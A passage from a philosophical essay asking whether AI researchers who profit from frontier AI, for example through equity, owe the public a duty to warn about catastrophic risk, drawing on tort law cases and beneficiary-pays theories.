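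### What if the public can expect to gain?

A developer might accept that exposing people to a risk can wrong them, but deny that developing frontier AI does. It could argue that the public has no complaint because the expected benefits, such as cures for diseases and higher incomes, outweigh the expected losses.

Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, contains a similar idea. Judge Learned Hand gave it a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *L* is the size of the loss it would prevent and *P* is the probability of that loss. On a broader version of this idea, a victim cannot recover any compensation from someone whose risk yields a net benefit to society.

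The formula helps the developer less than it might seem to, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. Suppose a six-month delay would cost the public $10 billion in delayed benefits and reduce expected losses by $30 billion (both numbers are invented). Skipping the delay would then be unreasonable even if the technology as a whole were worth trillions. To rebut this, the developer would have to show that it could not provide the same benefits more safely.

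A net benefit to the public can also leave many individuals worse off. Somebody with a fatal illness may reasonably welcome a gamble on a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old has more to lose from the same gamble. Even if everyone could expect to gain, most people have not agreed to the bargain. A developer that exposes people to danger in exchange for benefits they never requested is open to much the same objection as Hume's contractor.

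Someone can act reasonably and still owe something to the people affected. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, which damaged the dock but saved the more valuable ship. The Minnesota court found the choice reasonable but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. Similarly, a company could be right to develop AI and still owe something to the people it puts at risk.

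The defence is strongest when the risk is small, everyone who bears it also benefits, and slower development would save few lives. Some estimates of the risk from AI are not small. Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable".

### Fletcher and the risks that people do not share

George Fletcher proposed a different test in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972). He thought everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. People who expose one another to similar dangers have no complaint when one of those dangers causes an injury, but they do have a complaint when someone imposes a nonreciprocal risk on them, meaning one much greater than any risk they impose in return.

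Fletcher used this idea to explain existing law. Aircraft owners must pay for damage on the ground even if they took every care, because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft overhead. The same rule does not apply to mid-air collisions, since pilots endanger one another equally. It does apply to blasting and crop dusting, because few neighbours create comparable risks.

Frontier AI seems to fit this description. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which compares AI regulation with the rules for nuclear power, reports the claim that an AI catastrophe would result from a risk far greater than any the victims had created. The risk is not reciprocal even though researchers would suffer too. Similarly, a pilot shares the danger of a crash with the people below, but they do nothing to endanger him.

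Hurd asks what the unjust gain is in Fletcher's cases. In *Vincent*, the shipowner gained from the same act that damaged the dock, but an airline gains nothing when its plane falls on a house. She reasons that if the airline has gained unfairly, the gain must come from enjoying an activity that puts other people at unequal risk. In her example, a man who keeps an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, starts to gain unfairly when he brings it home, and his unfair gain ends when he leaves the gate open and the ocelot mauls a child.

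On Fletcher's logic, the harm is therefore incidental. As Hurd puts it, "persons should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms." That means people should pay for all the nonreciprocal risks they impose, including those that never hurt anyone.

That conclusion would help the argument from profit, because a researcher's equity gains value while the risk continues, and a catastrophe might well destroy it. But Hurd offers the conclusion as a criticism of Fletcher's theory. Tort law has always required harm before anyone pays compensation, and Fletcher kept this requirement, so she thinks his theory contradicts the law it is meant to explain. She also finds it puzzling that Fletcher would excuse a person who could not have known of the danger, since someone who takes another person's umbrella by an honest mistake still has to give it back.

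### Are Hurd's objections decisive?

Hurd's argument shows that Fletcher's theory describes tort law poorly. Someone making a moral argument about AI researchers doesn't need to describe tort law, so they could accept the conclusion that Fletcher avoided. They would then have to answer three objections that Hurd makes to taxing people for risks.

Hurd's administrative objection is that the scheme would be impossible to run. The owners of rottweilers, unlit staircases and dead trees would all have to pay into a fund. Working out whether a pit bull's owner owed his neighbour anything would mean adding up every danger each posed to the other, including the neighbour's tractor and pond. Hurd admits that this is only a practical difficulty. It is less serious for frontier AI, because few companies develop the most capable models and the risks other people pose to them are unlikely to offset the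 risks they create.

The conceptual objection is that risks are not objects in the world. If physical laws determine what happens, the safe was always going to either fall or stay up, so its true probability of falling was one or zero. Any probability in between reflects what somebody knew. Hurd asks whose knowledge should count, and why a person should owe anything because of a probability calculated from a viewpoint that is neither hers nor her victim's.

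If a researcher believes AI development is dangerous, we can assess her duty using her own estimate of the risk, even if others dispute it. Evan Hubinger, for example, has published his estimate. The case is harder for a colleague who thinks the danger is negligible. If only her own beliefs counted, she would have no duty, and researchers would have a reason to avoid investigating the risk. It seems better to ask what she should believe given the evidence available to her, although people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too.

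Hurd adds that nobody can say which risks to compare. A pouncing ocelot and a falling safe could both count as "risks from above", along with golf balls and pigeons. Fletcher recognized this problem himself. But people mostly care about their chances of death or serious injury, and much less about which direction the danger comes from. Comparing those overall chances would avoid the more absurd categories, although nobody can estimate them precisely.

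The most serious objection is the moral one, based on the example of the suspended safe. Hurd's case is strongest when the victim never learns of the risk, because she counts fear as a harm. Many people already know that AI may be dangerous, and some are afraid of it, so her case does not quite fit AI. Her view also oddly implies that if an unknown risk harms nobody, a researcher who reveals it might be the first person to do any harm, by frightening people. That seems to misdescribe what is wrong with keeping people ignorant of a danger they could still do something about.

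### A right not to be put at risk

David McCarthy reached a similar position to the one Hurd attributes to Fletcher, but started from rights instead of unfair gains. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his theory, which combines two claims:

- Each person has a right that others not impose risks of harm on her.
- Other things being equal, someone who infringes another person's right must compensate her.

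Together these claims mean that a person can owe compensation as soon as she imposes a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that this "appears bizarre", since hardly anyone seeks compensation for a near miss. They explain that compensation for a risk need not involve a payment. A risk worsens a person's prospects, so whoever imposed it has to restore those prospects to what they would otherwise have been. McCarthy describes two main ways to do so.

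Under the Direct Payment rule, the person who imposes a risk immediately pays its expected cost, which is $10 for a one in ten chance of losing $100. Under the Natural Lottery rule, that person guarantees full compensation if the harm occurs. If it doesn't, no money changes hands, but the victim had the guarantee all along. To an observer, this rule looks just like ordinary negligence law, which is how Handfield and Pisciotta reconcile the theory with what courts do.

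The theory is most useful where nobody can prove who caused an injury. Suppose people have a 10% chance of getting a cancer, and a careless company exposes them to a chemical that raises the chance by 5 percentage points. The company has probably caused a third of the cancers, but no patient can show that hers is one of them. Under another rule, Risk Proportionality, the company would pay each patient a third of her loss. The same method could divide responsibility among several AI developers whose models all contributed to a danger.

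Handfield and Pisciotta add a Hybrid rule, under which people pay for the risks they create but only those who suffer harm receive the money. In their example, ten drivers each impose a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver owes nine payments of $10. The total, $900, would cover the four or five injuries that such driving causes on average.

Handfield and Pisciotta also argue that the theory reduces the role of luck. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men carelessly fired towards a third, and only one of them hit him. If only harm creates a debt, the man who missed owes nothing, although he was just as careless. They concede that this argument begs the question as it stands, since their opponents think the injury is what distinguishes the two men.

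The theory also needs an account of what counts as imposing a risk. If a hang-glider lands in a field where people walk, either the pilot or the walkers could count as the source of the danger. Under negligence law, the answer depends on who was careless, and Handfield and Pisciotta say the theory could adopt the same standard. Nobody would then impose a risk if everyone took reasonable care, so a developer that followed every sensible precaution would owe the public nothing, even if its technology remained extremely dangerous. People who worry about AI usually worry about careful companies as well as careless ones, so they would need a stricter standard.

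### What would a charge for risk look like?

Under the Direct Payment rule, the charge for a risk is its probability multiplied by the loss. Suppose a company will profit $200 million from a new model that could cause an accident that costs the public $50 billion. These numbers are invented.

| Chance of the accident | Charge for the risk | Profit left after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $199.5 million |
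| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $195 million |
| 1 in 250 | $200 million | none |
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | a loss of $300 million |

The company breaks even when the chance is 1 in 250, because $200 million is 1/250 of $50 billion. If the chance is higher, the company loses money on average by releasing the model, so it has a financial reason to make the model safer or withhold it.

The charge does not depend on the profit. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the company owes $5 million whether the model earns $200 million, earns $400 million or loses money. If the shareholders divide the charge in proportion to their holdings, a researcher who owns 0.1% of the company bears $5,000 of it, however much her shares have gained.

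McCarthy's theory and Hurd's reading of Fletcher give only limited support to a duty based on profit. McCarthy's theory explains how a person can owe something before any harm occurs, but the amount depends on the danger, so someone who created the same risk without pay would owe just as much. On Hurd's reading of Fletcher, the gain helps explain why payment is due, because it is the unfair advantage that the payment corrects. But the size of the payment still depends on how far a person's risks exceed other people's. A rule that took the whole $200 million would need a different justification.

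The probability is also very uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe their experts' judgements as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so the two could differ by up to about tenfold. An error of that size could turn a $50 million charge into a $500 million one.

### Mehta and Babstock

Two supreme courts have considered what a business owes for dangers it creates while making money. In *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), M.C. Mehta asked the Supreme Court of India to close the plants at a Delhi chemical complex owned by Shriram, a fertilizer manufacturer, because they endangered the community. In December 1985, while the case was pending, oleum gas escaped from one of the plants, and two legal organizations sought compensation for the people it had hurt.

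Chief Justice Bhagwati held that an enterprise in a hazardous industry must compensate everyone whom an accident harms, even if it took all reasonable care. He reasoned partly that if the law permits an enterprise to carry on a hazardous activity "for its profit", it must presume that the permission is conditional on the enterprise absorbing the cost of any accident. He also held that a larger and more prosperous enterprise must pay more, because the payment has to deter it.

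The court reasoned that only the enterprise has the resources to discover hazards and "to provide warning against potential hazards". It gave this as a further reason for making the enterprise pay after an accident, and did not create a separate duty to warn. It based the point about warnings on what the enterprise is able to do, and treated profit as a reason for the enterprise to bear the costs.

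In the Canadian case, *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020), Douglas Babstock wanted to sue the company that licensed electronic gambling machines in Newfoundland and Labrador, according to a plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's decision. He said the company should have warned players about the risks of addiction and suicidal thoughts, and he asked it to hand over six years of profits to everyone who had paid to play. This remedy is called disgorgement, which means giving up a gain because of how one obtained it, regardless of what the victim lost. The players deliberately claimed no individual losses because having to prove them would have made it harder to sue as a group.

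The court refused to let the case proceed. Five of the nine judges rejected every claim, and the other four would have allowed only a claim for breach of contract. All nine agreed that carelessness that causes no loss cannot support disgorgement. Writing for the majority, Justice Russell Brown said that people have a right not to suffer damage from unreasonable risks but no right to be free from the prospect of damage, and that "the mere creation of risk" is not wrongful conduct (Supreme Court of Canada, *Canada Supreme Court Reports*, 2020).

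Brown also argued that if anyone exposed to a risk could claim all the profit from it, the money would go to whoever sued first, with no reason why that person deserved it more than the others. The same problem arises with an AI researcher's shares, because billions of people bear the risk and none of them has a better claim to the shares than the rest.

The decision has limits. The players did not allege that the dangers had materialized, or that a warning would have led them to gamble less. Brown left open whether a court could order disgorgement once carelessness had caused damage. He also accepted that a court can order disgorgement without proof of loss for some other wrongs, such as a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes).

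The two judgments conflict less than their language suggests, because both make payment for a dangerous activity depend on harm. The Indian rule attaches a condition to the activity from the start, so it works like the guarantee in McCarthy's Natural Lottery rule. The Canadian court also denied that the risk itself was a wrong. Its reasoning is a serious objection to the claim that researchers must surrender their gains because of a pure risk, but a weaker one to the claim that they have some lesser moral duty. As Butt argued about beneficiaries, a person can have an obligation that no court should enforce.

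### When the harm is too great to compensate

A guarantee of compensation protects people only if money could make up for the harm and somebody could pay it. Handfield and Pisciotta borrow a case from McCarthy in which scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops the cancer, no sum is likely to compensate her for an early death. But the added risk is small enough that she might have accepted it beforehand for a fee, so the scientists can compensate her for the risk now.

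A company's wealth sets a second limit. If the company in the invented example has only $10 billion when its model causes $50 billion of damage, its guarantee covers a fifth of the loss. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee leaves the public with an expected cost of $4 million, which the company could make up only by acting in advance, either by paying or by reducing the risk.

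*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends making developers of frontier models liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, but only up to a cap. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, and the paper notes that a company's solvency usually limits what it pays anyway. The scheme would help victims of an accident that the insurance could cover, but they or the state would still bear any loss above the cap.

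Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a guarantee of compensation would be worthless. Paying people in advance is possible in principle but quickly becomes unaffordable as the risk grows. If each of eight billion people would accept $5 (again an invented figure) to bear a one in a million chance of extinction, the total cost would be $40 billion. Many people would refuse any sum to bear a 10% chance.

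If the people who impose such a risk owe the public anything, they must provide it while the risk still exists. They could make the technology safer, slow its development, or ask the people they endanger to agree to the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying Jones whatever would have persuaded her to accept the radiation if the scientists had negotiated with her first. She could have negotiated only if someone had told her about the danger.

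## Does profit add anything for people who also build the technology?

Most AI researchers help create the risk they profit from. They train the models and find ways to make them more capable, and part of their pay is equity. Contributing to the risk is already a good reason for them to owe something to the people it endangers, so it is unclear what the equity adds.

### The redundancy objection

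Butt's version of the beneficiary-pays principle covers only benefits that people receive involuntarily. *Innocently Benefiting from Injustice*, a University of Oslo description of a research project on the principle, gives a version from Robert Huseby. It covers only someone who gains from an unjust act "that he did not perform", and only if nobody else has a stronger duty to compensate the victim. Neither version covers a researcher who applied for her job and helps to build a dangerous model.

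The Oslo project contrasts the principle with a Contribution Principle, under which anyone who contributes to an injustice acquires a special duty to address it. The project treats contribution as the more demanding and more widely accepted ground for such a duty.

One objection to the whole argument from profit is that once we know a researcher helps create a risk, we may learn nothing more about what she owes by finding out that she also made money from it.

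Norbert Anwander's *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) supports the objection. It replies to Thomas Pogge, who held that people in rich countries have a duty not to contribute to the unjust impoverishment of others or profit from it, and that how much they should do about it depends on how much they contribute and benefit. Anwander assumes the duty not to contribute but doubts that there is a similar duty not to benefit. He argues that people do not harm anyone simply by benefiting, although the actions that profit them probably also support the unjust system. Because contributing and benefiting so often go together, it is easy to blame the profit for what is wrong with the contribution. It is easy to make the same mistake about a researcher's equity, since she earns it by doing the work that creates the risk.

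Anwander still thinks that benefiting can give people positive duties to help. A researcher could then have two grounds for the same duty, contributing and profiting, just as a lifeguard has two grounds for rescuing his own daughter. But the lifeguard would have to rescue her even if she weren't his daughter. Profit matters to the argument only if it changes what a contributor owes or creates a duty for someone who did not contribute.

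### What follows from strict liability?

Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause even when they are not at fault. Couto (2018) argues in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* that anyone who accepts strict liability has a reason to accept a parallel duty for people who benefit.

In one of her examples, Adam is riding his motorcycle carefully when Elisabeth pushes Betty into the road. He hits Betty, and Elisabeth leaves the country. Because of her injuries, Betty misses the final interview for a job she would have got, and it goes to Jennifer, the only other candidate. Under strict liability, Adam has a duty to Betty because he caused her injuries, and under the beneficiary-pays principle, Jennifer has one because she gained from them. Neither Adam nor Jennifer did anything wrong, so under both principles a certain kind of causal connection is enough to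 create a duty.

Couto does not think every causal connection is enough. Suppose Lisa throws a stone that damages Anna's garden and the hedge between Anna and her neighbour Leïla. Leïla finds a piece of gold in the damaged hedge, which only makes up for her own losses. The gold is causally connected to the wrong against Anna, but Leïla has no net gain, so she owes Anna nothing.

Couto rejects one defence of the principle that might explain why benefiting should be one of the connections that count. The argument is that someone innocent must bear the loss, and that leaving it with the victim is no fairer than passing it to the beneficiary. She objects that this would equally justify passing the loss to everyone who shares the victim's birthday.

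Couto prefers what she calls the Normative Connection Argument, which draws on two defenders of strict liability. Matthew Kramer argues that anyone who infringes a right owes a remedy, even if they are blameless. If a court follows every rule and still jails an innocent man for six years, it owes him at least an apology. John Gardner argues that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it, and becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as repairing the damage. Couto suggests that when a wrongdoer cannot repair the damage, this reason could pass to the people who gained from the wrong.

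Couto admits that these arguments assume the beneficiary is the right person to take over the duty, and that this assumption rests on our judgements about cases. She tests it with a case in which terrorists promise that, if they injure enough victims, they will send cheques for €10,000 to ten random people. She thinks someone who received a cheque and then met one of the injured would feel that they owed the victim at least a strong justification for keeping the money.

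Her argument will not persuade anyone who rejects strict liability. She also confines it to innocent beneficiaries, because she thinks a duty for other beneficiaries needs a different basis. But her example can be changed to cover someone who both causes a harm and gains from it. Suppose Adam is the other candidate for the job Betty wants. He injures her, she misses the interview, and he is hired. He should help with her medical bills, as he should in the original example. It seems he should also ask the employer to interview her, which he would have no reason to do if he had never applied for the job.

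If that is right, benefiting can add to the duties of people who cause harm. But Adam's gain gives him a duty about the job and doesn't change his duty about the injuries. The law similarly treats disgorgement and compensation as different remedies. Tom Parr, who also defends duties based on benefit, holds that a "morally tainted" good gives any beneficiary, including a wrongdoer, an extra reason to give it up. A researcher's profit may therefore give her an extra reason to give up the profit, but her reason to reduce the danger by warning the public seems to come from her work.

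### Benefits that people choose

According to Miles Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, the political philosopher Avia Pasternak argues that people have a duty to the victims of a wrong not to benefit from it. In her view, someone who benefits involuntarily need only give up what she gained, but someone who could have refused the benefit may owe more.

Pasternak's example is a company that knowingly hires an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. The contract lowers the company's costs. If the factory cannot fully compensate its workers, she thinks it is reasonable to make the company pay them more than it gained from the contract.

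Her account fits AI researchers better than the standard principle does, because they choose their jobs and know that their pay includes equity. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016), Pasternak and Robert Goodin argue that even someone who could not have avoided a benefit may lose her innocence if she intends, in certain ways, to profit from the wrong.

But the company in the factory example is also a contributor, since its orders help keep the factory in business. If a delivery went wrong and the company lost money on the contract, the workers would have suffered just as much, and the company would have done just as much to support the people who mistreated them. It would be odd if the loss cancelled what the company owed the workers. Pasternak may be right that the company owes more than it gained, but its contribution, rather than its profit, could explain why.

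### Five people and one company

We can separate profit from contribution by imagining five people connected to one frontier developer. Suppose they all hold the same beliefs about the danger, based on the same evidence, so none has a duty merely because she knows more. Suppose also that contributing to a grave risk creates a duty to warn people about it.

| Person | Helps to build the models? | Gains when the shares rise? | Has a duty to warn? |
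|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with equity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same researcher on a flat salary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company cook with equity | Hardly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Former researcher who kept her vested shares | Not any more | Yes | Yes, because of her past work |
| Outside shareholder | At most by supplying money | Yes | Doubtful |

The researcher on a flat salary could earn the same in a harmless job, so she gains nothing from working at the developer. She still trains the same models and exposes the public to the same danger. It would be strange for her to say she need not warn the public because her employer gave her no shares.

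If two researchers kept quiet about a risk, people would probably judge the one with equity more harshly, because she grew rich while the public remained uninformed. But they may be judging her motive. If they learned that she kept quiet out of shyness and had never thought about the share price, much of the difference would disappear. Greed can make a person more blameworthy for breaking a duty without making the duty any stronger.

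The cook is a better test than the researcher of whether profit alone can create a duty. He holds as many shares as the researcher, but the models would be just as dangerous without his work. Suppose a school cook has the same beliefs about AI but no shares. If the school cook has no duty to warn the public, it is hard to see why the company cook has one. *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, an abstract for a conference talk, defends the opposite view, that benefiting by itself creates a duty.

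A milder version of that view is more plausible. If a frightened neighbour asked the company cook how he could keep the money, he would owe her an honest answer. She would have no reason to ask the school cook the same question. Couto similarly holds that a beneficiary and a bystander may both regret what happened, but only the beneficiary has a duty to express that regret to the victim. Profit could therefore give the cook a duty to answer people who ask, which is much less than a duty to warn everyone.

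The former researcher no longer adds to the risk, but the models she worked on may still be in use, and later ones may rely on her methods. If she gave all her shares to a hospital, she would no longer have her gain, but the danger she helped create would be no smaller. She would still seem to have a duty to warn, so that duty cannot depend on the shares.

An outside investor who bought new shares in Anthropic's public offering gave the company money that it could spend on building models. An investor who bought shares a month later paid another investor instead. Both profit if the price rises, but only the buyer in the offering directly financed the work. If we think she owes the public more, we are again basing the duty on contribution rather than profit.

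### Does holding shares sustain the risk?

Barry and Wiens's sustaining-harm criterion could also give the cook and the shareholder a duty to warn. Susan, for example, sustains John's loss for as long as she keeps his stolen car. The criterion would apply to a shareholder if owning her shares similarly keeps the public in danger.

A shareholder usually does not sustain the risk by keeping her shares. Susan can end John's loss by returning the car, but a shareholder who sells only passes her shares to another investor, and the company goes on training models. In theory, selling could lower the share price, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and attract staff with equity. But at Anthropic's offer price, 10,000 shares were less than a millionth of the company, so selling them would have had almost no effect. Unvested equity has a larger effect because it encourages researchers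 to stay, but it then sustains the risk through their work.

The charge for risk in David McCarthy's theory suggests a more promising argument. If a developer has not paid a $5 million charge, its shares are worth more than they should be, and a person who owns 0.1% of them holds $5,000 of value that the public has a claim to. Her position is much like that of someone who holds the proceeds of a theft, and Barry and Wiens's criterion would apply to her.

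This argument covers the cook and the outside shareholder, but only if McCarthy is right that a risk creates a debt before it causes harm. It also makes profit irrelevant, because a shareholder who bought at the top of the market and has lost half her money still holds $5,000 that belongs to the public, if she owns the same fraction of the company. She owes the public that money, and warning them would not repay it.

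### When one person's contribution is small

Contribution may not explain every researcher's duty either. An engineer among thousands of employees can say that if she left, the company would replace her within weeks and the public would face the same danger. If she is right, she has hardly contributed to the risk, so the premise of the redundancy objection is false in her case.

Pogge's argument about world poverty met the same difficulty. As the University of Oslo project explains, critics replied that an ordinary citizen's vote, taxes and shopping have too little influence to count as contributing to an unjust global order. It is easier to show that citizens of rich countries benefit from that order. A defender of the argument from profit could use the engineer's gain as a second ground for a duty to warn, in case her contribution proves too small to matter.

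Her excuse is weak, however. If ten people push a car over a cliff when nine would have been enough, each can say the car would have fallen anyway, yet all ten helped to push it. The excuse is least convincing for senior researchers, who have scarce skills and influence over what the company builds. Profit is most useful as a second ground for the duty to warn when applied to junior and support staff, whose work makes the least difference.

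Some philosophers think a beneficiary's duty begins only when the contributors cannot or will not do their part. On this view, profiting gives the cook no duty to warn the public while the company's leaders and researchers speak openly about the danger. If they all fell silent, the duty might pass to him. His shares would explain only why it passed to him before it passed to strangers.

### Gong's two conditions

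The application of the beneficiary-pays principle to AI researchers is largely unargued in print. The nearest published proposal concerns who is responsible after an AI system has done damage. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, addresses cases in which nobody had enough control over an AI system to seem responsible for a bad outcome. He would assign responsibility primarily to people who meet two conditions:

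- **Prerequisite control.** They intentionally and voluntarily exercised some earlier control, and this caused the later situation in which nobody had control.
- **Expected benefit.** They expected to benefit personally when they did so.

Suppose a manager at an investment firm lets an AI system trade without human approval because she hopes for a bonus. Months later, the system causes a market crash that nobody could have predicted or stopped. On Gong's view, she is responsible for the crash because she controlled the decision to remove human approval.

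Researchers with equity could meet both of Gong's conditions if a model they built escaped human control. But the condition about benefit only narrows the group of people who already meet the condition about control because of what they did. Gong's proposal therefore does not apply to the company cook, who expects to benefit but never had any control over the models.

Requiring "personal benefits" is also a doubtful way to decide which developers bear primary responsibility. Two programmers might release equally dangerous models, one for pay and the other as a volunteer. If "personal benefits" means money, the volunteer escapes primary responsibility, although she made the same choice with the same result. Sam Altman, who had no equity in OpenAI in early 2026, would have a better excuse than the engineers who work for him. A broader definition could include fame, influence and the pleasure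 of solving a hard problem. The volunteer and Altman would then probably qualify, but so would almost anyone who does anything voluntarily.

Gong has a reason to favour the broad reading. He claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions. That is plausible if almost every voluntary act brings some expected benefit, but hard to believe if only money counts as a benefit.

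His condition also differs from the beneficiary-pays principle because it concerns what people expected to gain. A researcher whose shares became worthless in the crash would still meet it, though she would have no gain to give up. Expecting to benefit can show that someone risked other people's safety for her own sake. That makes the expectation a reason to think worse of her choice, more than a separate source of duty.

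In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap, so the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. If he is right, there may be no gap for Gong's conditions to fill. Expected profit might still help decide which of the many contributors should act or pay first, a smaller role than creating their duties.

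### Almost everyone gains something

Profit also doesn't clearly distinguish AI researchers from the public. People use AI models at work, patients may receive better treatment, and pension funds own shares in technology companies. If every gain from AI created a duty to warn, nearly everyone would have that duty.

The researchers' gains might seem to have a closer causal link to the injustice than everyone else's. Unterreiner contrasts two tests for whether a gain comes from an injustice. On the "but-for" test, it does if the person would not have gained without the injustice. This includes too much. In one of his examples, an armed robbery delays Jenny's train, and she uses the spare time to buy a lottery ticket that wins a million dollars. The test counts her winnings as a gain from the robbery. On the "proximate cause" test, the injustice must be the most immediate cause of the gain.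 This may exclude too much, since the immediate cause of a researcher's gain is that investors decided to pay more for the shares.

The developer's intentions don't distinguish its staff from its customers either. The Oslo project suggests that a restaurant owner may owe a ruined competitor more if somebody destroyed the competitor's restaurant to benefit the owner. A developer gives its staff equity so that they share in its success, which makes them intended beneficiaries. But it also intends its customers to benefit, because otherwise they would not pay.

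An office worker who saves an hour a week with AI may face the same chance of catastrophe as a researcher with millions of dollars in shares, but the researcher gains much more relative to that risk. If the chance is substantial, the worker probably loses overall, while the researcher may come out ahead. This is a difference of degree, however, and establishing it requires some way to measure what the researcher gains.

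### What should her gain be compared with?

Duus-Otterström notes that philosophers can set the baseline for measuring a benefit in several ways. For a researcher, the baseline could be either her life in another job or her life if nobody developed frontier AI. The other job should be harmless, because if it were at a rival developer that paid almost as much, she would seem to gain very little, even if the whole industry had made her rich.

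Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher earns $4 million over four years, including equity. She could have earned $1.6 million in harmless work. If frontier AI did not exist, her skills would be less valuable and she would have earned $1.2 million. Suppose also that frontier AI adds 5 percentage points to her chance of an early death, and that she values avoiding each point at $100,000.

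| Comparison | Extra pay | Cost of her own added risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a harmless job and development continues | $2.4 million | None, because she faces the risk either way | $2.4 million |
| Nobody develops frontier AI | $2.8 million | $500,000 | $2.3 million |

The two baselines produce similar results here, but the results diverge as the danger grows. If frontier AI adds 10 percentage points to her chance of an early death, her net gain compared with a world without frontier AI falls to $1.8 million. At 28 points, the gain falls to zero.

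On that baseline, the more dangerous the technology is, the less a researcher gains from it, and the weaker any duty based on her gain. If she thought catastrophe was likely, she could say she loses more than she gains and so owes the public nothing as a beneficiary. A duty based on her contribution, by contrast, grows with the danger, as one would expect of a duty to warn.

A defender of the argument from profit can avoid this result by using the other baseline, or by looking only at the money the researcher received. Barry and Wiens can ignore whether a recipient is better off because they base the duty on sustaining a harm, but someone who thinks profit itself creates the duty cannot.

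### Researchers who work on safety

Developers also pay some researchers to make AI less dangerous. Unterreiner discusses a similar case from the film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco spokesman accuses an anti-smoking campaigner, Ron Goode, of wanting a teenager with cancer to die so that Goode's budget will go up. Goode does owe his job to the harm tobacco causes, and he could have worked for an insurance company instead. Pasternak's view seems to imply that Goode should pay a penalty as a voluntary beneficiary, which Unterreiner finds absurd.

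Unterreiner proposes that people act wrongly when they voluntarily accept the benefits of an injustice and intend to use that injustice primarily as a means to their own benefit. Goode may therefore keep his salary if he took the job to fight the tobacco industry. But if his diary showed him celebrating each rise in teenage deaths because donations were going up, he would be acting wrongly.

A safety researcher's salary resembles Goode's, since nobody would pay her to reduce the danger if there were none. Unlike Goode, whose employer did not pay him in tobacco shares, she also has equity, which can rise in value when her company moves faster than she thinks wise. On Unterreiner's view she could probably keep both the salary and the equity, as long as she took the job mainly to make AI safer. But his view would also excuse many of her colleagues who make the models more capable, because they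 would be just as rich if the models were harmless and so do not use the danger as a means to anything.

The redundancy objection is weaker for safety researchers. If a researcher's work lowers the overall risk, she is not contributing to it, so contribution cannot explain why she would have a duty to warn, and her profit might be needed to explain it. But some safety work also makes models more reliable and easier to sell, and a researcher whose work mainly has that effect does contribute to the risk.

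A safety researcher can reply that her work already gives the public something in return for her profits. That is a good answer while the work succeeds, but it fails if she discovers that her methods do not make the models safe. She then has a reason to warn the public, because she knows that a protection other people may be relying on has failed, and that reason would be just as strong if she owned no shares.

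## Why would the duty be to disclose rather than to pay or quit?

Even if a researcher who profits from frontier AI owes the public something, what she owes need not be a warning, because philosophers usually describe a beneficiary's debt as one of money or goods. In *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, Saba Bazargan-Forward defines the beneficiary-pays principle as a duty to compensate the victim by transferring benefits to her. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* similarly presents the theories in this field as reasons to "relinquish or transfer" benefits. A researcher who warns the public transfers no benefits and may keep all her shares.

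Butt leaves more room for a warning. He argues that a beneficiary must lessen or rectify the effects of the wrong, and that she must give up her gains only if doing so achieves that. If a warning would lessen the effects and a payment would not, his wording seems to allow a duty to warn. But he is writing about wrongs that have already left someone worse off, and his examples involve property or money.

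Anyone who thinks that profit creates a duty to disclose must explain why a researcher who profits owes the public disclosure in particular. She could instead compensate people, give up her gains, leave her job or try to make the technology safer.

### Compensation and giving up the gain

Compensation would do little for people who face a risk that has not yet harmed them. All of Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units are worth $232.5 billion at the offer price. Divided among eight billion people, that would be about $29 each. The payment would make nobody safer, and without an explanation few people would know what it was for.

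Disgorgement, or giving up the gain, is hard to apply to an AI researcher because her shares never belonged to the public, so she cannot return them to it. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry consider gains that cannot be returned. In their main example, a man of 50 learns from his late father's papers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He traces the applicant who should have had the place and finds that this man has had an unhappy life, including time in jail. The son cannot give back his education, so Goodin and Barry think he should give up the cash equivalent of what it was worth to him.

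They then vary the example in ways that bear on AI:

- A fire has destroyed the waiting list, so the beneficiary knows only that one of 1,000 rejected applicants lost a place because of him. Goodin and Barry say that he must still give up the gain, even though it is unclear who should receive it. If they are right, a researcher cannot keep her gains merely because billions of people have an equal claim to them.
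- Ten students got in through bribes, but only one applicant lost a place. All ten should give up what they gained, which comes to far more than the applicant lost. Goodin and Barry suggest that the surplus could pay for measures against bribery in the admissions office.
- The father's letters hint at a bribe but do not prove one. If the education was worth $100,000 and the chance that a bribe secured it is 30%, the son could give up $30,000. A researcher who is unsure whether her company is wronging anyone could make a similar calculation.

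The suggestion about preventing bribery fits AI best, because a researcher who spent her gains on independent safety tests would help people before any harm occurred. Goodin and Barry allow that a beneficiary may sometimes keep part of a gain that has become inseparable from his own efforts. A researcher could make this argument about equity she earned through years of skilled work.

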